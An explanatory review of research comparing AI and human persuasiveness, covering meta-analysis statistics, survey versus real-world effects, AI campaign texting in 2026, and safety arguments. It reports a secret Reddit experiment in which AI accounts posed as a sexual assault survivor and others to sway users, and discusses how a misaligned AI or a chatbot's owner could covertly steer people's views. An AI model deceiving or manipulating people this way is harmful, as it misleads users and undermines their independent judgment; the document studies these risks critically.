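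### What the next study might find

The article does not state τ² in its text, but its table of sample sizes makes it possible to estimate the value:

1. Using 4/n for each estimate gives a typical sampling variance, s², of about 0.0031.
2. With an I² of 0.76, τ² must be about 0.0031 × 0.76 / 0.24 = 0.0098. The true effects therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.10.
3. The confidence interval is 0.141 wide, so SE = 0.141 / (2 × 1.96) = 0.036.
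4. The margin is 2.23 × √(0.0098 + 0.0013) = 0.23.

The prediction interval is about −0.21 to 0.26. A rougher calculation that treats all 12 estimates as equally precise gives −0.23 to 0.28. As a check, these sample sizes and a τ² of 0.0098 imply a standard error of 0.036, which matches the published one.

On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the next study's true effect could be anywhere from a 5-point lead for people to a 6-point lead for AI. Reading a political argument typically moves opinion by only 2 to 7 points in total, so this range covers almost every result one could reasonably have expected. The chance that the true effect favours AI is about 58%. Sampling error would make the measured effect vary even more. In a study with 600 participants, it could range from about a 7-point lead for people to an 8-point lead for AI (−0.27 to 0.32 standard deviations).

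Even this range is uncertain, because 12 estimates are too few to measure heterogeneity well. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for I² of about 58% to 86%.

Hölbling and colleagues found insufficient evidence of a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, and they argue that researchers should stop treating the question as a simple contest between the two. Citing the average effect as proof that AI is no more persuasive than people goes further than their conclusion.

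### Which studies went into the average

Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases for papers with "persuasion", "persuasive", "persuade" or "persuasiveness" in the title, together with a term such as "AI" or "GPT". This search missed relevant experiments with other titles, such as *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*. It ended on 22 May 2025, so it also missed the 2026 conversation experiments.

The researchers read 49 papers in full and excluded 38 for their methods and four because they lacked the necessary statistics. They wrote to the four papers' authors but did not get enough information.

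The final list also omits two large comparisons with "persuasion" or "persuasiveness" in the title. One is the 24-model experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had more participants than all seven pooled studies together. The other compared GPT-4 with political consultants. There may be good reasons for the omissions, such as missing statistics, but the two studies would have added a lot of evidence on single messages.

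The 12 estimates also mix different outcomes, including quiz answers, policy support and, in two experiments on pro-vaccination messages, perceived message effectiveness (how persuasive readers think a message is). Hayes and Meader concluded that message quality is not a good measure of persuasion because AI's lead in their experiment was smaller for attitudes and behaviour than for message quality. If that is true more generally, the vaccination experiments could overstate AI's advantage.

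### Trying to explain the differences

A moderator is a feature of a study, such as the AI model it tested, that might explain why its result differs from others. Hölbling and colleagues tested three moderators: the AI model, the format (single message or conversation) and the subject area. None was significant by itself. Combined in one statistical model, the three explained 82% of the variation between studies, and five coefficients were significant.

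This looks impressive, but the 12 estimates represent only seven combinations of model, format and subject. The combined model has six adjustable numbers, an intercept and five coefficients, so it was almost bound to fit them closely. Adding up the coefficients gives the AI lead that it predicts for each combination:

| Studies | Format | AI model | Estimates | Predicted lead (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
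| Timed debates | Conversation | GPT-4 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Other political conversations | Conversation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | −0.02 |
| Quiz | Conversation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | −0.07 |
| Health stories | Single message | GPT-4 | 2 | −0.05 |
| Vaccination messages | Single message | GPT-3 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Propaganda articles | Single message | GPT-3 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Policy messages | Single message | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 2 | −0.05 |

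One of the significant coefficients implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, by g = 0.22. In the table, the only studies that share a format and subject but used different models are those on vaccination messages (GPT-3, g = 0.17) and health stories (GPT-4, g = −0.05), and the coefficient is the difference between their estimates. But the vaccination experiments used ordinary messages and asked readers how effective they were, while the other two used stories and measured attitudes or intentions. The human writers were different too. Each estimate measures AI's lead over a particular group of people, so GPT-3's could be higher just because it was compared with weaker writers.

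The coefficient for format is even harder to believe. When format was tested alone, using a single message lowered AI's lead by 0.05, which was not significant. In the combined model it lowered the lead by 0.49, or about 12 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, which is more than the whole effect of a typical message on opinion. The combined model also predicts a lead of 0.44 for GPT-4 in conversations about health, a combination that none of the studies tested.

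In the quiz study, Claude led human persuaders by 7.6 percentage points, or roughly g = 0.17, but the combined model predicts a small lead for humans. Either the model fits this study badly, or the researchers entered a different figure from the headline result. Their data and code are public, so others can check.

Hölbling and colleagues warn that the combined model may be overfitted, so it may describe quirks of these 12 estimates instead of a general pattern. They also suggest that differences in study design distorted the simpler comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The same problem affects the combined model, but they still use that model in their discussion to suggest that conversation gives AI an advantage. Conversation may well do so, but the evidence for this comes from other sources.

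### Changes between versions

The preprint counts seven estimates from single messages and five from conversations in one passage, but eight and four in another. The table of studies supports seven and five, and the published article uses those numbers throughout. The test result is the same in both versions (P = 0.525), so the mistake was probably only in the text.

A larger change came earlier. The September version of *The Persuasive Power of LLMs* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) analyzed eight studies with 20,184 participants. The published article has seven studies but still has 12 estimates, so removing a study can't have been the only change.

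| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 8 | 7 |
| Participants | 20,184 | 17,422 |
| Average g | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| I² | 65% | 76% |
| I² left after the combined model | 14% | 36% |

The average hardly changed, but the percentage of unexplained heterogeneity more than doubled. With so few studies, a small change in which ones are included can greatly affect how well the moderators seem to explain the results.

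### Are unpublished studies missing?

If researchers publish striking results but not disappointing ones, a meta-analysis will be biased. Small studies are the most likely to go unpublished, because a large study is expensive and usually gets published whatever it finds. A small study also needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so the small studies that remain after publication bias tend to show unusually large effects.

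Egger's test looks for this pattern by fitting a straight line:

gᵢ / SEᵢ = a + b × (1 / SEᵢ)

If small and large studies give similar results on average, *a* should be close to zero. Hölbling and colleagues found that it differed significantly from zero (P = 0.018).

Trim-and-fill instead estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the average, temporarily removes the same number of extreme results from the other side, and recalculates the centre. It then puts the removed studies back and adds an invented mirror image of each. Here it added no studies, and the abstract concludes that the risk of publication bias is low.

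Egger's test and trim-and-fill probably disagree because of one unusual result. The funnel plot, which shows each effect against its precision, is roughly symmetrical except for a small experiment with a large AI lead. The researchers link this result to personalisation, so it must come from the debates in which GPT-4 could see its opponent's personal details. Egger's test uses the actual size of each effect, so one extreme small study can tilt its regression line. Trim-and-fill mainly uses ranks, and the most extreme result gets the highest rank however far it is from the others, so it has less influence.

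Small and large studies here also differ in what they tested. The three largest estimates come from political conversations with Claude and from propaganda, while the smallest come from GPT-4 debates and stories. A link between study size and effect could therefore reflect these differences, even if no studies are missing.

Neither method is reliable with 12 very different estimates, so "low risk" is too confident. The four papers without usable statistics are a more concrete concern, because their results exist but aren't included in the average.

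### Other meta-analyses

Huang and Wang had already reported parity in August 2023, after pooling 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI was less effective than people at changing what participants intended to do, but there was no significant difference for perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour. The two meta-analyses cover mostly different things, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Huang and Wang included many AI communicators other than language models, and published before most of the experiments on text by language models. Their results also varied with the AI's role and the experimental setting, which the average doesn't show.

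A newer meta-analysis gives a different answer. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, built a system of AI agents that finds studies, extracts their results and pools them. Maier and Feuerriegel worked on this as well as on the 2025 meta-analysis, which served as the benchmark. In July 2026, the system took about half an hour and $1.50 to produce its own version:

| | Hölbling and colleagues | AutoSynthesis |
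|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Estimates | 12 | 20 |
| Average g | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| I² | 76% | 88% |
| Egger's test | P = 0.018 | P = 0.006 |

Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the two averages as close because they differ by less than 0.20. That is a generous standard, since most gaps between AI and humans in this field are smaller than 0.20. Neither average falls inside the other's confidence interval, and someone who looked only at statistical significance would conclude from one average that AI is more persuasive and from the other that there is no clear difference.

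Three problems make the automated result less trustworthy. The question given to the system asked about "non-LLM or human-authored control messages", which is broader than a comparison with human persuaders. The system included one paper about which messages people prefer, and the researchers regard this as an error. It also took 20 estimates from only eight studies, and the method description includes no adjustment for estimates from the same study. Without one, the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

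AutoSynthesis also extracted different numbers from some of the same studies. For the seven estimates the researchers could match, the correlation between the two meta-analyses was 0.69, so the effects in one account for less than half of the variation in the other. AutoSynthesis gives DeepSeek v3 an average lead of 0.28. If this comes from the quiz, it is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's overall lead of 3.3 percentage points over human persuaders, or about g = 0.07.

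Findings about moderators also conflict. AutoSynthesis found a larger AI advantage in politics (0.18) than in health (−0.02), while the 2025 meta-analysis found the opposite in its combined model. Of the four models for which AutoSynthesis pooled results, GPT-3 had the lowest average effect and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest.

Even if the new average is right, it predicts the next study's result poorly. Treating the 20 estimates as equally precise gives a prediction interval of about −0.24 to 0.53 for the true effect in a new study. AI would be more persuasive in most new studies, but people would be more persuasive in roughly one in five.

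Some meta-analyses with similar titles are not relevant. *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (2026), for example, is about computer-generated characters in advertising.

### Do the 2026 conversations contradict the average?

The table converts AI's leads in the conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues to g, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points, so that they can be compared with the meta-analyses.

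| Comparison | AI's lead in points | Approximate g |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 | 0.33 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 0.24 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 | 0.22 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 0.18 |
| Coached debaters | 4.1 | 0.16 |
| Coached debaters against slowed AI | 0.0 | 0.00 |

All but the first fall within the prediction interval of −0.21 to 0.26 from the 2025 meta-analysis. An average near zero is therefore compatible with a clear AI lead in some settings. But the interval is so wide that falling within it is only weak support for the meta-analysis. The interval also applies only to new studies similar to those in the meta-analysis, whereas these experiments used much newer models, with instructions to rely on facts.

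Format explains the direction of the difference better than its size. The simple comparison of formats in the 2025 meta-analysis implies an average AI lead of about 0.00 for single messages and 0.05 (about 1 point on a 100-point scale) for conversations. Even at the upper end of the confidence interval for the format difference, the average lead for conversations would be about 0.14, or 3.4 points. AI's lead in 2026 was larger than that against every group.

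The combined model does worse. It predicts a tie in political conversations with Claude 3 models, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the most persuasive model in the 2026 experiments. This shows that the coefficients are no use for forecasting what current systems can do, though it isn't a strict test because Opus 4.6 is several generations newer than the Claude 3 models.

The 2026 experiments are more informative about heterogeneity because they varied the conditions while keeping the task the same. Limiting AI to human length and speed cut its effect by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 standard deviations. Replacing random laypeople with coached debaters cut its lead by about the same amount. Both changes are larger than 0.10, the estimated standard deviation of true effects across the studies in the 2025 meta-analysis. Researchers could therefore get results as different as those in the literature just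 by choosing different human persuaders or a different length limit.

Adding the three new attitude experiments to the old pool, with one estimate each and τ² unchanged, would raise the average from 0.02 to about 0.07. That would be too high for the single messages in the old pool, where AI and people were about equally persuasive, and much too low for the new conversations, where AI led by around 0.2.

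## Ecological validity: from paid surveys to everyday influence

Almost all the evidence so far comes from people who were paid to read a text or have a conversation. Ecological validity is how closely an experiment's conditions match those in which people would normally encounter such text. Outside a survey, people can ignore a message, hear the other side answer it, distrust whoever sent it, or agree with it and do nothing. An experiment can be realistic in one of these ways but not the others.

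### The price of attention

In a survey experiment, everyone in the treatment group sees the message. A campaign has to find its audience first, so its effect depends on two numbers:

average shift across everyone targeted = share who engage × average shift among those who engage

Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Consistent with this, a message one standard deviation above average in the 24-model experiment was only about 1.6 times as persuasive as the average one.

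*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of persuading one voter, starting from two survey experiments with 10,417 participants in total. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition at state colleges, and a three-minute video of a teacher made the same case. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks. In the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was compared with campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and again the chatbot had no advantage.

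The researchers then bought ads on Meta that invited people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. Including about 5 cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If 5% of those people changed their minds, each persuaded voter would cost $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
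|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than ads because the calculation assumes that ads keep only 1% of their survey effect on YouTube, while the chatbot keeps 100% of its effect. The 1% is the lowest answer Chen and colleagues got when they asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an ad's effect would survive there. The median answer was 14%, at which an ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Even the cheapest chatbot option is better value only if ads keep less than about 2% of their survey effect.

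Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. Their transcripts also suggest that survey participants were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who arrived through Meta. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their opinion on a policy such as college tuition, and that change may not affect how they vote.

Cost is also a poor guide to how many people each method could persuade. Prolific, the survey platform, has about 110,000 active users in the US, so chatbot conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad offering $1, and 73 of them (0.9%) typed at least two messages. If half of American adults saw the ad and responded at the same rate, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. A month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000. The chatbot could therefore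 persuade more people than the YouTube campaign, but only if the response rate among these few thousand people held for 130 million. Chen and colleagues warn that it might not, partly because people respond better to ads from a university.

The chatbot part of the estimate is already out of date. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 19,145 participants and newer models, which were more persuasive than campaign ads. But better models do not necessarily make it cheaper to start a conversation. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute says it is unclear to what extent people would choose to have long, fact-filled conversations outside a survey.

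### Hearing the other side

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The US experiment had more than 2,000 participants. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

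Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table shows how much more likely they were to choose a candidate after talking to an AI that argued for that candidate than after talking to one that argued for the opponent.

| Election | AI argued for | Difference in vote choice |
|---|---|---|
| US | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| US | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
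| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

These effects are larger than those of typical political ads, but Lin and colleagues did not compare the AI with a person making the same case. Chen and colleagues directly compared ads and chatbots on policies and found a chatbot advantage only with newer models. The advantage over ads may therefore depend on the model, the topic or the ads used for comparison.

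The differences in the table also combine a shift towards Harris with a shift towards Trump. When Lin and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the conversation, the pro-Harris AI had raised Harris's support by 2.1 points and the pro-Trump AI had raised Trump's by 1.4. Each participant talked to only one of them. If the same voters talked to both and the effects added up, Harris's margin would improve by 0.7 points. Real campaigns don't reach the same people equally, so the effects wouldn't fully cancel, but an experiment with one persuader measures the effect of a campaign that has no competition.

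Readers of Belluzzo and colleagues' debates saw both sides, but they judged the debaters and did not report whether their own opinions had changed.

A rival campaign or a journalist could also point out false claims and make them backfire, but nobody had that role in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments against expert humans. In those conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

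### Trust in the sender

Once a conversation has started, knowing that the persuader is an AI seems to make little difference. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned their chatbot to introduce itself as an AI or as a person, and the two versions were equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. In Lin and colleagues' study, the AI shifted participants' views even though, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, they knew it would try to persuade them.

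Trust may matter more before the conversation starts. Someone who joins a university survey has reason to think the chat is harmless, while a text from an unknown number could be a scam. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested whether people in the US and UK consider such outreach legitimate. It reports two penalties, one for trying to persuade people and one for using AI. A campaign could therefore lose some goodwill among everyone it contacts to persuade the few who reply. Experiments that measure only attitude change among people who complete a conversation would miss that loss.

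In everyday life, human persuaders can already know the person they want to persuade, an advantage that experiments between strangers remove. A volunteer texting a friend may be less well informed than Claude but much more likely to get a reply.

### From opinion to action

Lin and colleagues measured what people said they would do, which is closer to action than a policy opinion, but nobody checked whether these people voted. They also asked how likely people were to vote. In the US, the median answer before the conversation was already 100%, so most people had no room to increase. Among Harris supporters who were less than certain to vote, the stated likelihood of voting was 5.2 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris AI than after talking to the pro-Trump AI. The equivalent difference for Trump supporters was 4.0 points.

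In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action directly. They counted people as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. Talking to an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also raised donations, by 8 pence on average in the first experiment.

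These large effects on behaviour were uncorrelated with the effects on attitudes, and different things seemed to drive them:

- **Information:** Across the 15 conditions in the first experiment, the more people said they had learned, the more their support for the petition rose (r = 0.87). Learning did not predict signing (r = −0.15).
- **Strategy:** In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies.
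- **Audience:** Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who did.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the other results. Each condition in the first experiment had roughly 430 people, so chance could easily move its signing rate by 2 points, which would obscure any real correlation. The results on strategy are more convincing because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies and saw a similar pattern in both experiments.

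AI's advantage over expert humans in the attitude experiments is a poor guide to who would collect more signatures, because the AI models had instructions to lead with information, the approach that did worst for signatures. Claude did beat professional canvassers at raising donations, but its prompt was about what a donation would achieve.

Participants in these experiments still signed petitions inside a paid survey, moments after the conversation. Someone who means to sign at home has to remember, find the page and not get distracted. Survey answers can predict real behaviour to some extent, such as which headlines people share, but signatures collected on the spot are weak evidence about actions that take effort a week later.

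### The secret experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. This looks like a good place to test AI persuasion because people take part by choice and without pay, and rival commenters answer back.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. In preliminary results, the researchers reported that AI comments earned deltas, which users award to comments that change their view, three to six times as often as human ones. They also reported that comments tailored to the poster's personal characteristics ranked in the 99th percentile of users.

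None of the people in the discussions had consented to the experiment. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, reports that the researchers told the community's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told users on 26 April.

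The university defended its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit announced legal action. The university said the researchers would not publish the results and its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly.

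Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, call the research flawed but consider the ethical breach the bigger problem. For several reasons, the experiment is weak evidence that AI is more persuasive than people.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped more than half of them because users later deleted them, leaving 478. People who deleted their posts may have been less open to persuasion, or annoyed by the replies. If the AI had earned no deltas on the missing posts, its rate would fall by 55%, and "three to six times" would become about 1.4 to 2.7 times. A fair calculation would also have to remove or restore the human comments on the same posts.

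The human baseline has the same weakness as the random Twitter users in the tweet experiment, because some Reddit users reply quickly without much hope of changing anyone's mind. The bots could also invent a relevant life story whenever it helped, so part of their success may come from lying, which human commenters could do too.

A delta also does not measure how far an opinion moved, because a poster can award one whether a comment changed their whole view or just one part of it. People who post there have already said they are open to persuasion. The experiment suggests that AI comments can persuade real users in a real discussion, but its percentile is not a reliable estimate of how AI compares with skilled people.

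OpenAI has used the same community for a different test, in which raters score AI and human arguments written in response to opinions from the site. The people who held those opinions take no part. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on raters' perceptions, because how persuasive people think a message is rarely predicts how much it changes minds. The Reddit experiment at least tested arguments on the people who held the opinions. OpenAI's method avoids deceiving people and allows a more controlled comparison, but a high percentile in its test reflects how raters scored the arguments, not whether the arguments changed minds.

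### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

By 2026, some US campaigns were using AI to text voters, including that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI" in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli, citing the CBS report, says only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbots. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

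Suppose that everyone who replied moved as far as the participants in the experiments against expert humans, whose attitudes shifted by 12.9 points immediately after talking to an AI. The average shift across all the voters targeted would be:

0.017 × 12.9 = 0.22 points

After 5 to 10 months, the effect in those experiments had fallen to 1.9 points, which gives an average of 0.03. The table repeats the calculation with two other reply rates. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that a group supporting a state Supreme Court candidate sent AI-powered texts to more than 1.1 million people and got over 10,000 replies. The highest figures come from a vendor's claim in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026).

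| Campaign texts | Share who reply | Immediate average shift | Average shift months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign in the CBS report | 1.7% | 0.22 points | 0.03 points |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court race | 0.9% | 0.12 points | 0.02 points |
| Vendor's claim | 5–10% | 0.6–1.3 points | 0.1–0.2 points |

Even 0.22 is probably too high. A reply might be "stop" or an insult, and only a minority of people stayed in the conversation for long. If only 10% to 20% of those who replied had a conversation like the ones in the experiments, the average would drop to between 0.02 and 0.04 points. But the calculation also assumes that people who read the text without replying were unaffected, and some of them may have changed their views slightly.

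These are points on an attitude scale, not votes. A campaign that texted 300,000 people would get 5,100 replies at a reply rate of 1.7%. If each conversation raised the chance of voting for the candidate by 2.1 points, as the pro-Harris AI did, the campaign would gain roughly 107 votes. That could decide an extremely close race, but most campaigns would need many more replies for the chatbot to matter.

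### Is attention the bottleneck?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing an established view is harder still. He says these bottlenecks will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether someone uses it for fraud or to help people quit smoking.

Tadepalli makes a similar argument and adds evidence from outside the laboratory. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI messages had produced a late swing, he argues, the Republicans should have beaten their polls. He also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above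 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

The reply rates support the argument about attention, but the election results add little. An AI-generated ad may contain a synthetic picture or voice, but it can't answer a viewer's objections, so its failure is weak evidence about AI in conversation. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the ads. Polls can miss for many reasons, such as who turns out, and an average shift of 0.2 points would be too small to detect given a four-point error, so the results would look much the same whether the chatbots had worked as the experiments predict or had no effect.

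The evidence on covert operations has a different weakness, which is that OpenAI can report only the operations it detects. An operation that passed as ordinary public opinion would be harder to detect than one whose accounts replied to each other. A list of known failures therefore can't rule out successful operations, though it doesn't show that any exist. OpenAI's first report, from 2024, also predates the models that beat expert humans.

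*Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues' study of the Russian-backed site DC Weekly, is good evidence that a real propagandist can use AI to publish more without obvious damage to quality. But the survey participants read the articles because researchers gave them the text, so the experiment can't show whether publishing more brought the site more readers. It might not have if the site's reach was limited by readers' attention rather than by the number of articles it published.

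Tadepalli also suggests that people who agree to take part in these experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Hackenburg and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt that this explains AI's advantage. Of the participants who initially opposed the position their partner argued for, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human partners. AI's lead was also significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. But all of these participants had agreed to join a survey, so the subgroups can't show how people who never join surveys would respond.

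A field experiment could test both parts of the argument. Researchers could wait until people reply to a campaign's text, then randomly connect them to a persuasive chatbot or one that discusses something neutral. This would measure the effect on people who chose to engage, and the reply rate would show how many such people there are. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take about 400 survey responses per group. Wisconsin's 10,000 replies could have supplied those if enough people had answered a follow-up survey. Comparing everyone a campaign texted with everyone it didn't would be very expensive, because reliably detecting an average shift of 0.22 points would take about 200,000 responses per group.

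### When people go to the chatbot

Campaigns have to interrupt people to reach them, but many people already go to chatbots for information. About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, and about four in ten use them to search for information, according to a June 2026 Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Some use them to decide how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude gave her links to voter guides and described each race, then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, another candidate.

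People in this situation have already given the chatbot their attention, and probably some trust, so the main obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli describe is much smaller for a company whose chatbot people consult than for a campaign that texts strangers. If a fifth of voters asked a chatbot about an election, and its answers moved them by an average of 1 point in the same direction, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.2 points. This is about as large as the estimate for the text campaign, but averaged over all voters instead of one campaign's list.

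The persuasion experiments can't show how much everyday AI use changes votes, because their models were told to argue for one side. The Los Angeles voter asked for help with a goal she had chosen herself, and someone with the opposite goal might have received the opposite advice. The effects of such answers would largely cancel out across voters unless a model consistently favoured one side. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly vary the information people get when they ask their own questions, then follow them until they vote.

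## How much weight safety arguments can place on the findings

Writers on AI safety use persuasion experiments to support three arguments: that AI makes mass disinformation more effective, that it gives whoever controls it an advantage in political and commercial persuasion, and that a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could talk people into acting for it. Each argument depends on several premises, and most experiments test only one.

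### Mass disinformation

The disinformation argument goes like this:

1. AI-written propaganda persuades readers about as well as human-written propaganda.
2. AI text is much cheaper, so propagandists publish more of it.
3. The extra text reaches more people.
4. Enough of those people change their beliefs or behaviour to cause harm before anyone corrects them.

The argument doesn't require AI to write better than people. What matters to a propagandist is the total effect:

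total effect = texts published × readers per text × average effect per reader

In the experiment with real propaganda, GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points and the originals by 23, so GPT-3's would need only about 20% more readers to have the same total effect. A finding that AI and human writers are equally persuasive would support the argument that AI propaganda can match the effect of human propaganda if it reaches enough readers.

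The evidence for the first premise is strong, because several teams found that AI-written text was about as persuasive as text by lay writers, propagandists and consultants. A model may refuse to write propaganda, but a propagandist can pick one that complies. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, while the other models they tested promoted them.

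The main evidence that AI increases output comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-backed site that published much more after it adopted AI tools. This is a single case, but the claim is plausible because text from a model costs little.

The weakest premise is that more text means more readers. Suppose a propagandist has $10,000, and an article costs $50 from a human writer or 50 cents from an AI, including a quick check. The budget pays for 200 human articles or 20,000 AI ones. If every article attracts 1,000 new readers, AI increases the audience from 200,000 to 20 million. But if only 200,000 people will ever visit the site, the extra articles add no readers.

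The propagandist could instead publish 200 AI articles for $100 and spend the other $9,900 on advertising. YouTube ads cost 5 cents per person reached, so that money would reach another 198,000 people. The cheaper text would therefore roughly double the audience, which is much less than a hundredfold increase.

There is little field evidence of even that. Tadepalli writes that a group called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip company Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but he has no measurements of their effect.

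Costello and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the last premise too. Corrections reversed the effect of AI promoting a conspiracy theory. Promoting a theory also had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while debunking one had a large positive effect. People who believed the AI's false claims may therefore not have spread them much. But researchers can show a correction to everyone in an experiment, while many people who see propaganda online never see one.

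### An advantage for whoever controls the AI

The advantage argument also has four premises:

1. AI changes people's minds more than the human persuaders a rival could hire.
2. Whoever controls the AI can get people to engage with it.
3. Rivals can't match its influence or cancel it out.
4. The effect lasts until people vote or buy something, or the controller can keep renewing it.

The conversation experiments are the best evidence for the first premise. In issue 462 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2026) calls the results "definitive" and says AI is now better than people at text-based persuasion "with real world consequences". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models were used in the experiments. "Definitive" is slightly too strong for policy opinions in a text chat, since one team ran all the comparisons with experts. It is much too strong for commercial persuasion, because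 nobody in the experiments tried to sell anything and the only spending decision was how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity.

The low reply rates to AI texts show that political campaigns struggle to get people to engage, but this is much easier for a company whose chatbot people already consult.

Rivals can also use AI. Suppose two candidates each use AI or human persuaders to talk to a different 10% of voters, and the immediate effects match those in the experiments (12.9 points for AI and 7.3 for humans). If only one candidate uses AI, that candidate gains an average of 10% × (12.9 − 7.3) = 0.56 points over the other across the electorate. If both use it, neither gains an advantage. Anyone can buy access to most of the models in these experiments, so a lasting advantage would have to come from better training, more money or a larger audience.

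A company that runs a popular chatbot has an advantage that rivals would struggle to cancel out, because they can't join its conversations. *Believe Me*, an essay on what the experiments mean for journalism, argues that the danger is people not knowing whether the system they ask for information is an honest broker or serves someone else's agenda, rather than chatbots debating them into submission. The company also controls training and prompting, the strongest ways to make a model more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute points out that these techniques make models less accurate, which might help outsiders notice their use.

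An AI might change users' views without its owner intending it. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* says that talking to an AI can shift people's views even when persuasion is not its explicit aim. This does not show that a company can steer millions of users in a direction it chooses, which no experiment has tested.

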